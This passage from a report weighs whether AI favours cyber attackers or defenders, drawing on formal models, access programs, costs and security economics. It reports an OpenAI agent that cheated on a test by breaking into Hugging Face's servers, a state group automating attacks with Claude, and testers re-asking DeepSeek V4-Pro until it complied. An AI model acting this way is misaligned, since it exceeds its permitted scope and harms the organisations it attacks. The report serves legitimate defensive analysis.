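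Bono next asks which side gets more from a little extra AI. The ratio R divides the increase in breach probability from one more unit of attacking AI by the decrease from one more unit of defensive AI. Below 1, the defender's extra unit has the larger effect, and above 1 the attacker's does. R₀ is the ratio at the starting point, before either side has deployed any AI. For a defender with several similar attack surfaces,

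R₀ = αN^ρ / [δ₀·s·(1 + γ(N − 1))]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | How much the attacker's first units of AI strengthen its attacks |
| N | The number of attack surfaces |
| ρ | How thinly the defender's signal capacity spreads as surfaces multiply: 0 if each keeps the full amount, 1 if they divide a fixed amount equally |
| δ₀ | The effectiveness of defensive AI before the attacker adapts to it |
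| s | The defender's capacity to process signals |
| γ | How far signals from one surface help to detect attacks on the others, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully) |

A company has a high γ if an odd login to its email system prompts an immediate check of the payroll server, and a γ of zero if separate teams watch the two systems and never share what they find.

Set α = 0.5, δ₀·s = 2 and ρ = 1, which means a fixed team of analysts has to divide its attention. R₀ then depends on how many surfaces there are and how much the defender shares signals among them:

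| Attack surfaces | No sharing (γ = 0) | Some sharing (γ = 0.2) | Full sharing (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 25 | 1.2 | 0.25 |

Without sharing, a defender with ten surfaces goes from a comfortable advantage to a clear disadvantage, even though its AI is just as good. A modest amount of sharing restores the advantage at ten surfaces. With these numbers, the ratio stays below 1 for any number of surfaces if γ is at least 0.25.

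Automation could achieve the same thing. If AI took over the analysts' work so completely that extra surfaces didn't stretch the team at all, ρ would be 0. A company with 100 surfaces and no sharing would then have the same ratio, 0.25, as a company with one surface.

### What Bono proves and what he assumes

Bono describes full sharing as completely neutralizing the attacker's advantage from multiple surfaces. This is true of the ratio, and sharing makes each extra unit of defense worth buying, but a company with more surfaces is still more likely to be breached. If each surface has a 1% chance of a breach, a company with ten has about a 10% chance of at least one, and a company with 100 has a 63% chance.

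A low R₀ also doesn't guarantee that the defender's advantage will last. The more defensive AI there is, the more an attacker gains by learning to defeat it, so R rises as the defender invests. Suppose each unit of attacking AI initially reduces the effectiveness of defensive AI at a rate of 50%. On a single surface, with the other values unchanged, R equals 0.25 + d before the attacker has deployed anything. Once the defender has deployed more than 0.75 units, the next unit of attacking AI has more effect than the next unit of defense. The defender's investment has still made it safer, but it can't assume that further spending will be as effective.

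Bono measures a and d in units of deployment rather than in dollars, so R is also not a cost ratio like Glaser and Kaufmann's. If a unit of defense costs five times as much as a unit of attack, an R of 0.25 becomes 1.25 per dollar, and the attacker gets more for its money.

Bono proves some general results. If the attacker's AI does not wear down defenses too quickly, there is at most one outcome in which both sides deploy AI and neither wants to change how much it deploys. If the contest has only one stable outcome, both sides end up there wherever they start. In this model, defenders who adopt AI late suffer more breaches on the way but aren't permanently worse off. This gives Zuckerberg some support against critics who fear the transition, although the theorem doesn't show how long the transition takes or how much damage it does.

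Bono's results are proofs about a set of equations. He assumes the formula for breaches, treats all surfaces as alike, and takes γ as given, with no cost for raising it. He doesn't estimate any of the quantities from data, so nobody can use the model to tell whether a real company's ratio is 0.25 or 25. He also notes that sharing signals can't stop an attack that arrives through a compromised supplier and can only help catch what the intruder does next. His claim that firms overspend on their own protection and underspend on shared detection is an economic argument that goes beyond the proofs.

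### Why defenders might gain more from AI

Bono presents the model partly as a formal version of an argument by Chad Heitzenrater of RAND, a research organization, that AI may reduce attackers' advantage under the right conditions. In the model, those conditions are that attackers' AI doesn't erode defenses much and that defenders share signals well. Other research gives several reasons to think defenders could meet them. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected nine arguments favoring defenders and nine favoring attackers. He concludes that AI will strengthen some and weaken others, so there is no single answer to which side it helps more.

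Defenders have an advantage in knowing their own systems. A software company can search its source code, while an attacker may have only the finished product, and a network's owner can see activity that an outsider can't. The National Academies' group thinks this could become a structural advantage in the long run, with AI continuously finding and fixing flaws and looking for intruders. The better defenders can see their own infrastructure, the more this AI can do, and attackers would struggle to match it.

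Defenders' access to source code may not stay an advantage for long. Schneier's essay in CSO predicts that AI will soon be able to find flaws by analyzing a product as sold, without the source code. Attackers can already read the code of open-source software. How a particular company has arranged its network is harder to learn from outside, so defenders' knowledge of it should remain an advantage for longer.

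Defenders can also slow attackers down, because they control the systems an intruder has to cross. They can add checks, divide a network into sealed sections or plant decoys. According to CSET's summary of Lohn's work, delay and friction could let defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, provided that AI reliably performs the tasks that now overwhelm defenders and that defenders keep up with faster discovery of flaws. The summary calls that advantage "far from guaranteed". Delay helps most on a monitored network, where an obstacle that adds ten hours to an attack gives staff or their AI ten more hours to notice it.

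The strongest case for detection is *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (2026), by Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. He argues that attack depends on deception and defense on detection, and that AI is good at detection but poor at deception. He distinguishes efficiency (doing more with less) from effectiveness (reliably achieving a goal without being caught). AI clearly makes attackers more efficient, he writes, but may make the most skilled ones less effective, because models fall back on familiar tools, behave unpredictably and invent facts. Large defenders gain in both efficiency and effectiveness because they have more data for AI to analyze.

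The intrusion at Hugging Face supports part of this. Maschmeyer points out in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* that the rogue OpenAI agent took 17,600 actions in four days, trying flaws indiscriminately, and that Hugging Face caught it quickly with the help of its own AI agents. But that agent was trying to cheat on a test, and a criminal who wanted to stay hidden could instruct an agent to work slowly. That would sacrifice some speed, as Maschmeyer's theory predicts, though running a slow agent costs much less than paying a team of people to work slowly.

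Newer models have undermined Maschmeyer's claim about creativity. One of his main examples is XBOW, an AI system that topped a ranking of hackers in June 2025, largely by reporting many fairly simple flaws. In the AI Security Institute's tests, by contrast, the Astra models did original research and built their own tools. It is still unclear whether they can also avoid detection. Maschmeyer says the theory depends on the limitations of today's kind of model, on both sides adopting AI, and on defenders patching the flaws they find.

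### Software with a proof

The most lasting advantage for defenders might come from formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise description of what it should do. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs someone tries, a proof covers every possible input. If a proof rules out a whole class of flaws, not even the last few percent remain for an attacker to find, however many times they search.

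Proofs could also stop programmers from adding flaws like Copy Fail. If the Linux developers had required a proof that an ordinary user could never gain full control through the encryption code, they could not have produced one for the faulty version. But a proof shows only that a program meets its stated requirements, so the developers would have had to think of this one and state it correctly.

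The National Academies' group includes formal verification in its picture of continuous defense, and Zuckerberg also hopes for verifiably secure code. Verified code would leave two large gaps. First, old software is everywhere, and some of it has no security team or can't be updated, as CSO's essay points out about many internet-connected devices. Second, Schneier expects attackers facing near-perfect code to target people, use stolen passwords, or abuse features that work as designed. Even if a hospital's database were proven secure, a receptionist could still give a password to someone convincingly posing as a colleague.

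### Why attackers might gain more

The best-known argument on the other side, which Miotti made against Zuckerberg, is that an attacker needs to succeed only once. Lohn's list also includes the counterargument that attackers have to get past every layer of defense. Both can be true. If an attack takes ten steps and each carries a 20% chance of being caught, only about 11% of attempts succeed. But an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

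Layered defenses work well only when attempts are expensive or failures have consequences for the attacker. Otherwise, the attacker can keep trying. The Astra results show that attempts have become cheap. Defenders can respond by learning from each attempt to make the next one less likely to work.

Attackers also run out of good opportunities. The Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* gives the example of someone sending tailored scam emails to a company's employees. AI lets the scammer send more emails, but the scammer will gradually run out of employees who are easy to identify and whose social media contain useful details. This limit protects a single company better than it protects a whole economy, since a criminal who runs out of good targets at one company can move on to another.

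A 2025 campaign illustrates how the success of an AI-assisted attack depends on the attacker's aim. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude model to automate 80 to 90% of the work in attacks on about 30 targets, and only a few succeeded. Maschmeyer sees this as evidence for his theory, because a group that needed to break into one particular target would probably have failed. His reasoning holds for spies with a specific mission, but a criminal gang willing to rob any of the 30 would count the same result as a success.

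Attackers can also tolerate a tool's mistakes more easily than defenders can. If an AI tool works 95% of the time, an attacker loses one attempt in 20. A company that used an equally reliable tool to change 1,000 servers without checking might break 50 of them. The National Academies' group notes that generative AI has no clear guarantees about its behavior. The same model may therefore be good enough for an attacker to use but not good enough for a hospital to trust with its own systems.

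Defenders' past success against cyberattacks is a poor guide to the next few years if attacks were rare because attackers lacked skilled labor. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, points out that cyberattacks played a fairly modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, although many experts had expected them to be decisive. Sophisticated attacks took months of planning and thousands of hours of work, a constraint that capable AI could remove.

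Experts who disagree about the strength of these arguments often expect attackers to benefit first. Maschmeyer is more confident about the long run than the National Academies' group, but he too expects an early period when attackers exploit organizations that are slow to adopt AI, with small and medium-sized companies the most attractive targets. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, which focuses on trailing-edge organizations, finds that better AI defenses reduce their exposure only slightly. Premise 1 is plausible now for a large bank with modern software and a well-staffed security team, and may become more so, but it is doubtful for a small clinic with an old database, even if the clinic has access to the same model as its attackers.

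### Many defenders instead of one

These models suggest that a market would have to help defenders connect warning signs across their systems and find nearly all the flaws that attackers' tools can find. Extra spending that does neither may not be enough, even when defenders have far more money than attackers.

It is much less clear which part of the curve the world is on. The same rise in reported flaws could mean that defenders are close to finding them all or that they have barely started. Even the direction of recent change is disputed. In *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, Healey and Jain (2025) suggested that defenders might finally be gaining after decades at a disadvantage, and argued that defenders need to measure their progress, but they were writing before the models of 2026.

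The models also represent the defender as one party, which Garfinkel and Dafoe define as everyone with an interest in patching a system. In a market, those people work for separate companies with separate budgets, and how they cooperate can matter more than how much they spend.

Suppose 50 companies use the same program, which has 100 flaws, and each company searches it independently and finds 10. If each company protects only itself against the flaws it found, it has dealt with 10% of them, and an attacker who finds ten at random can almost certainly break into any given company. If the companies instead report every flaw to the software's maker and all install the resulting patches, they fix about 99.5% of the flaws, and the attacker's chance falls to about 5%.

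The companies spend the same amount on searching in both cases. Schneier imagines a market in which everyone who benefits when a company shares a flaw it found would pay that company, though he admits this "might be a stretch". Without such payments, a company that reports a flaw helps its competitors for free. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model and Bono's both omit companies' reasons for sharing or withholding what they find, so neither can predict which of the two outcomes competition would produce.

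## Who gets defensive AI, and when

Premise 2 of the market argument is that defenders get AI as good as attackers', in time to use it. A hospital, for example, needs permission to use the best models, because developers restrict who can use them. It needs money to run a model across all its systems. To act on the results, it also needs staff who can tell a serious flaw from a false alarm, and computers they can update without interrupting care. People call all of these "access", but a hospital can have permission and still lack money or staff.

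### Permission to use the best models

In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It chose staged access, in which selected defenders get a powerful model before the public does. The program began with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got the model, to search for flaws in their own code and in open-source projects.

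Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) the model reads and $125 per million it writes. At those prices, reading 10 million tokens of code and writing a million tokens of analysis costs $375, which any partner on the list could afford. Members agreed to share what they learned as far as they could.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing members this way makes sense because one fix in a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. A small clinic that would never qualify still benefits if its software supplier does.

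The clinic may have trouble finding out whether that company is a member, because Anthropic declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying to get in. In the June announcement, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, which about 200 organizations had at the time.

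In October, Anthropic expanded a separate scheme for security professionals and moved Glasswing's members into its top tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
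| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Organizations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | High-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, reviewed with the US government | None |

OpenAI has followed a similar course. It began vetting defenders in February 2026, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access that the company created in August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders its general models without the filters that screen ordinary users' requests. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI trained specifically for security research.

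Daybreak Red allows far more than Daybreak Blue. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% with Blue, while the specialized GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% with Red. The test covered only high-risk requests, so Blue may help much more with routine work. But a defender who has to prove that a flaw is exploitable will often need Red.

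OpenAI started with an even smaller group for GPT-6 Astra in September. Fortune (2026) reported that full use of its hacking abilities went to testers including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to extend this access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that the model would help defenders without too much risk of misuse.

### What a head start is worth

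Staged access helps only if defenders fix their systems before attackers get a similar model. For a single flaw, the time to spare is

M = L − (w + f + p + i)

where L is the lag between the first defenders getting a model and attackers getting one as good. The software's maker waits w for permission, takes f to find and confirm the flaw, and takes p to write a patch. The customer then takes i to install it. If M is negative, attackers have a model able to find the flaw while the customer is still exposed.

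The best public evidence on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 70 short hacking tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as a Claude model released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as a Claude model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag appears to be shrinking.

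Suppose a company that makes patient-record software needs one month to find and confirm a flaw and half a month to write the patch. Half a month is realistic for writing the patch, since Anthropic's May 2026 update on *Project Glasswing* put the average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview at two weeks. A well-staffed hospital then installs the patch in half a month, while one with two overworked technicians takes three.

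| | Months needed | Months to spare if the lag is 4 | Months to spare if the lag is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed hospital, maker admitted at once | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Understaffed hospital, maker admitted at once | 4.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Understaffed hospital, maker admitted two months later | 6.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 |

The head start may not protect the understaffed hospital even if its supplier is among the first members. If the supplier joins two months later, as the June group did, the hospital is safe only at the top of AISI's range. Even with a negative figure, a breach isn't certain, because an attacker still has to look for the flaw and choose the hospital as a target.

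Security teams outside Glasswing had to wait until October, when Anthropic opened its Mythos models to ordinary applicants, six months after the first partners got Mythos Preview. A lag of seven months would have left those teams one month for everything else. The delay did less harm than this suggests, because Anthropic's public models could already find many simpler flaws, and the October applicants got newer models than Mythos Preview.

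The formula also covers only one flaw. If a company has 300 confirmed flaws and enough staff to patch 50 a month, the last flaw will stay unpatched for six months, however quickly customers install patches. Earlier access would help this company less than hiring more people to write and test patches.

How long the lag will last is uncertain. At the pace AISI measured, open-weight developers would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But the institute warns that its results don't predict how quickly open-weight models will catch up with the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks* that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five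 English-speaking countries, also warned that month that models specialized for cyberattacks were only months away.

Attackers might not have to wait for an open-weight model. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), on the blog Qiaeru, recounts how a group on the chat service Discord reached Anthropic's restricted model by guessing its web address and using a contractor's access. For attackers who get in that way, the lag is the time it takes to gain access.

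### How much small models can already do

A head start would be worth little if free models could already do what Mythos Preview does. AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding and patching flaws, argued soon after the Glasswing announcement that they could do much of it. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes testing eight small or inexpensive models on a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, which Anthropic had presented as one of Mythos Preview's main discoveries. All eight spotted it, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens.

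AISLE's researchers made the task easier for the small models by isolating the function that contained the flaw and explaining how it fitted into the larger program, including that the function handled login data from the network and that the sender controlled a crucial length. Mythos Preview had found the flaw without anyone pointing to the function. A critical essay, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, says the small models also got a description of the vulnerability to look for. In describing the FreeBSD test, Fort mentions only the code and its context, but concedes that the prompt probably encouraged models to find something wrong.

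A reader then tried one of the models on the repaired version of the function, and it still reported a flaw. AISLE repeated the test with six models, running each three times on both versions. The models flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs, but they also raised a false alarm about the repaired code in 12 of 18. If a model with those rates on ordinary code scanned 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, it would find all ten and raise 6,660 false alarms. One repaired function can't establish the rate for ordinary code, but the calculation shows why somebody has to check a cheap model's reports.

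The small models did worse on harder tasks. Only one of eight fully explained a subtle 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. None worked out Mythos Preview's trick of splitting the FreeBSD exploit across 15 messages, though several proposed alternatives that AISLE did not test. Fort says the experiments don't show that open models can find and exploit such flaws from start to finish.

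AISLE's record is stronger evidence for its broader claim that the system around a model matters as much as the model. Without depending on Mythos Preview, AISLE found all 12 flaws fixed in one security release of OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. A skilled team, including a criminal one, can therefore do a great deal without special permission, but an understaffed hospital has nobody to build such a system.

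### What open release adds

In Zuckerberg's essay, Meta argues that the way to protect "the long tail of systems", the many smaller ones that no selective program will reach, is to give people security tools. Open-weight models suit this purpose because an organization can use one without applying to anyone, keep its data on its own machines and rely on the model remaining available. Anthropic, by contrast, reserves the right to end access to its program if it sees violations, and a US export control directive once suspended all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

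The essay also says that Hugging Face relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities during its security incident. The company's own *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a different use of AI, in which a system that sorts security alerts helped staff notice the intrusion. According to the disclosure, the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes such files, then took control of machines, collected login credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend.

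When safeguards on commercial models blocked its investigation, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyze the intruder's recorded actions, which took hours instead of days. The model ran on Hugging Face's own servers, so no stolen credentials had to leave the company. Hugging Face also says it closed the weaknesses, but doesn't mention using GLM-5.2 for that.

The safeguards hindered Hugging Face, the victim, but did not stop the intruder, an OpenAI agent. Even so, Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against such safeguards. It advised organizations to prepare for an emergency by choosing and testing a model they can run on their own machines.

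Vetted access could have solved the same problem if Hugging Face had obtained it beforehand. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, introduced less than a month after the disclosure, and Anthropic's Defense Access both cover incident response. But an organization that applies only after noticing an intruder may wait two days for a decision, and this attack unfolded over a weekend. As an AI company, Hugging Face also had its own servers and staff who know how to run models, which a school or clinic usually lacks.

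The main argument against open release is that attackers receive the same model at the same time and can remove its safeguards. The safeguards on DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model, barely slowed AISI's testers even before anyone tried to remove them. The model occasionally refused a hacking task, so the testers repeated the request until it complied.

Releasing the most capable model openly makes L zero in the head-start formula, which exposes every organization that needs any time to act. Releasing a model several months behind the best harms defenders less, because those with early access have already used a stronger model to look for the flaws the weaker one can find. Hugging Face used a model of this kind. Open release can therefore complement staged access, provided that fixes from the head start have reached ordinary users by the time the open model is released.

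### The price of running it

Even with permission, a defender has to pay for every search. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, points out that older automated security tools needed little computing power, whereas the strongest AI gets much of its ability from running for longer. If this continues, defenders may be unable to afford the best models for their whole attack surface, while an attacker can spend its whole budget on one part of it.

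A company with 200 separate systems could test each one by attacking it before criminals do. At the $168 that AISI reported for a successful Astra run, one round of tests would cost $33,600, and monthly rounds would cost about $400,000 a year. A bank could pay that, but many small firms could not. An attacker needs only $168 to try the system that looks weakest.

However, prices for a fixed level of ability are falling quickly. On tasks that two models of similar ability both solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another comparison, a task that cost $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 cost 28 cents with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. These are list prices, but they suggest that most organizations will soon be able to afford last year's level of protection.

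CNAS's concern remains if attackers keep moving to newer models, because the hospital needs protection against what attackers can do now. The burden is also smaller for widely used software than for systems an organization has built itself. When Microsoft searches Windows for vulnerabilities, it protects millions of customers, who don't each have to pay for the search. A hospital that has connected its old scanners to a new database has to check that connection itself or hire a company to do it.

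AI developers have subsidized some of these costs. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidized access, training and technical support for essential services. Qiaeru lists water utilities, power grids, local governments and community banks among the intended recipients. The training and support may matter more to a small water utility than the subsidized access.

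### Organizations that can't act

Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that models of the offense-defense balance leave out most companies because these models assume defenders will respond when threats grow. Many trailing-edge organizations lack even basic protections. In a government survey they cite, only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the previous year.

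Neglect of this kind may have been a reasonable gamble. Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of skilled attackers has protected weak organizations, since there were always more vulnerable companies than people able to attack them. Many people who might have become criminals took well-paid software jobs instead, and investigators could identify some of the rest from habits in their code.

By lowering the cost of an attack, AI can make a target profitable even if nothing about the target has changed. Suppose breaking into a clinic takes $5,000 of skilled labor and has a 10% chance of earning a $20,000 ransom. The expected return is $2,000, so a profit-seeking criminal leaves the clinic alone. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attack becomes worthwhile, and the clinic can't judge this new risk from its long record of safety.

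Murphy and Stone argue that matching today's best defenders won't be enough for organizations that lag behind, because attackers will write exploits faster and leave less time to patch. They recommend faster repairs and more resilient software, and want governments to encourage companies to modernize. They expect many companies to invest only after suffering substantial damage, as companies have tended to do.

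Their survey evidence shows weak preparation, but it doesn't measure how often these businesses are attacked or how much AI will increase that rate. The claim that scarce labor protected them is a plausible inference from the large number of easy targets. The fall in attack costs since they wrote in 2025 makes their prediction more urgent. A joint industry report that CyberScoop describes also warns that organizations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who find and use flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

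The same weaknesses can also keep an organization from getting permission. To apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, an organization has to attest that it uses multi-factor authentication and that, at least every seven days, it replaces the keys its programs use to reach the model. The rules become stricter on December 15. By the UK figures, about 60% of businesses would have to improve their security before they could apply. Anthropic has good reason to set these requirements, because a criminal who took over a poorly protected account would get access to the same model.

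### Buying protection as a service

Most small organizations will never run a security model themselves, but they could pay a company that has the permission, equipment and staff to do it for them. A clinic can't afford a four-person security team that costs $600,000 a year, but 60 clinics could share one for $10,000 each. If AI let the same team look after 300 clinics, the price might fall to $2,000 each, plus the cost of the AI.

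OpenAI and Anthropic both encourage this arrangement. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists consulting firms such as Accenture and security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Sophos that can build OpenAI's models into their products and services. The vendor keeps control of the model and gives the customer the results. Anthropic wants Mythos 5 to work the same way, so that a customer might receive a suggested patch but be unable to request an exploit. This removes much of the conflict between reaching more defenders and keeping the model away from criminals.

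Competition should help, since vendors can win customers by making protection cheaper and easier to use. But this arrangement does more to give clinics permission to use defensive AI than to give them the capacity to act on what it finds. A service can watch a clinic's network overnight and sort urgent alerts from harmless ones, but it can't decide when the clinic should close its booking system for repairs, and it can't patch a scanner whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates. An intruder who takes over a service that can install software in 300 clinics also gains a way into all of them.

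Some products are also unavailable to the smallest customers. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 in Claude Security, its tool for scanning code and suggesting patches, only to customers on its Enterprise plan. But a small firm that buys all its software may have no code to scan. It needs someone to install its vendors' patches and check that its backups work.

There is little evidence yet on whether AI services protect schools, hospitals or small firms. OpenAI's August announcement quotes executives from companies such as Accenture, Cisco and Cloudflare, but gives no figures on how many small customers those companies serve or whether those customers suffer fewer break-ins. Anthropic says in its announcement that its partners' tools already defend hospitals and utilities, but it also reports no results. The UK survey shows how weak security was at many businesses before these services existed. To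 test whether the services are improving security, researchers could offer one to half of a group of similar clinics and compare how long known flaws stay unpatched in each half.

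## How much defense firms buy, and what they leave to others

A hospital with access to good AI and enough staff to use it still has to decide how much protection is worth paying for. Premise 3 of the market argument is that those able to defend gain enough from doing so. The hospital's gain depends on how much of the damage from a breach it would bear itself. Its choice can also make other organizations safer or easier to attack.

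### What a firm should spend on itself

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built the standard model of a security budget. Without extra spending, a firm has a probability v of suffering a breach that would cost it L. If it spends z on security, the probability falls to S(z, v), so its expected net benefit is

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

Each extra dollar a firm spends on defense prevents less loss than the one before, so the firm should stop when the last dollar prevents just a dollar of its own expected loss.

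Suppose a breach would cost a hospital $5 million, and spending z dollars on security lowers the yearly probability of one to 0.2/(1 + z/$100,000). If the hospital spends nothing, its expected loss is 20% of $5 million, or $1 million. The first $100,000 halves the probability and saves $500,000 in expected losses. The second $100,000 saves about $167,000, and the third would save about $83,000. The best amount to spend is about $216,000, which leaves a 6.3% chance of a breach. A well-run hospital would accept that risk, because reducing it further would cost more than it saved.

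The $216,000 is about 22% of the original expected loss. Gordon and Loeb prove that for two broad families of breach function, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. For functions like the hospital's, the limit is 25%. If k is the expected loss divided by $100,000, the hospital should spend a fraction (√k − 1)/k of that loss, which reaches the limit when k is 4.

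The 37% rule has exceptions. According to a review of the model, *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), the mathematicians Marc Lelarge and Yuliy Baryshnikov extended the rule to many other breach functions, but other researchers found functions for which it fails. The rule also assumes that a firm can buy security in small amounts. A clinic that has to replace its whole records system before anything else will help might reasonably spend far more than 37% or nothing at all. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses, so their rule is no guide to protecting a power grid.

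Their second family of functions, in which highly vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect, suggests why some badly exposed organizations do so little. In one example with $400,000 at stake, a firm should spend nothing extra if its chance of a breach is below roughly 10% or above roughly 70%. A clinic with a very outdated database may be making a sensible choice for itself by leaving it alone, even if its patients would want the clinic to act.

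AI can change both the danger and the value of each dollar spent on defense. The table applies the hospital's formula to each change.

| | Best spending | Chance of a breach | Remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $216,000 | 6.3% | $316,000 |
| Attackers' AI doubles the initial chance of a breach | $347,000 | 8.9% | $447,000 |
| Defensive AI makes each dollar go twice as far | $174,000 | 4.5% | $224,000 |
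| Both | $266,000 | 6.3% | $316,000 |

Under this formula, the hospital keeps pace if AI raises the value of its security spending as much as it raises the danger. If AI helps attackers more, the hospital spends more and still ends up less safe, even though it has made no mistake. Competition among security vendors can therefore help a lot by making each dollar buy more protection. But the formula treats the danger as fixed, whereas real attackers respond to defenses. Bono argues that this response raises a firm's best level of spending.

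### Damage that falls on others

Now suppose the breach would also cost patients and other outsiders $5 million. The hospital would still spend $216,000, but the best amount for everyone together is about $347,000. The extra $131,000 would save the hospital about $93,000 and outsiders the same amount, so it is worth spending overall, but the hospital would lose money on it. If outsiders stood to lose $45 million, leaving the hospital with only a tenth of the total damage, the best amount would be $900,000.

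*Investing in Cybersecurity* explains how Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended the original model in 2015. They added the costs that a breach imposes on other organizations and individuals to the firm's own, and calculated the best level of spending from the total. Their result undermines premise 3 wherever outsiders bear much of the loss, which is common when personal data is stolen.

If AI strengthens attack and defense equally, the expected losses of outsiders, such as the patients, don't change. They rise if attackers gain more than defenders, or if AI increases the damage a breach does beyond the firm.

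Breaches can also spread from one organization to another. Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2016), in *Network security and contagion*, model a network in which each member chooses how likely it is to be immune to an infection. The probability that a member gets infected is

(1 − q) × P

where q is its chance of being immune and P is the chance that the infection reaches it. Some members are gatekeepers, meaning that an infection can reach certain others only through them. A company that remotely maintains computers at 300 clinics might be one. Its own reason to invest depends on how exposed it is, but the value of its investment to society depends largely on how many clinics it shields.

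The better the maintenance company protects itself, the less reason the clinics have to spend on their own protection, which offsets part of the gain. Even here, underinvestment is not inevitable. *Network Security and Contagion* (2013), an earlier version of the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, proves underinvestment only for networks with certain shapes, and only when the cost of protection rises steeply enough. Bono adds that their model fits supplier attacks poorly because it assumes that a customer's defenses work as well against an infection from a neighbor as against a direct attack. If intruders corrupt the maintenance company's software update, the clinics install it themselves, so their defenses are less likely to stop it.

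### Defenses that send attackers elsewhere

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider an attacker who sees everyone's defenses before choosing a target. Protecting one member of the network then pushes the attacker toward others, so members may together spend too much on protection.

Suppose a gang will rob one of two identical clinics, costing the victim $100,000. If neither has visible protection, each faces an expected loss of $50,000. If one clinic spends $20,000 to look like the harder target, the gang will choose the other, so the other spends $20,000 too. Each again has a 50% chance of being robbed, and together they have wasted $40,000. But if the protection also stopped half of all attempts, it would prevent $50,000 in expected losses for that $40,000 and would be worth buying.

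Diversion matters only when attackers have to choose among targets. A gang with four skilled members can't attack every clinic, so a clinic that deters it makes the others more likely victims. But a gang that can run an AI agent against every clinic for a few hundred dollars each may attack them all. Protecting one clinic would then add little to the danger for the others, and overspending would be less of a concern. Malware could still spread between clinics, so there would still be reason to expect them to spend too little.

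### Locks and hidden trackers

Car theft offers better evidence on these side effects than computer security does. A visible steering wheel lock encourages thieves to try the next car. LoJack is a hidden radio transmitter that police switch on remotely after a car is stolen. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so every car becomes riskier to steal.

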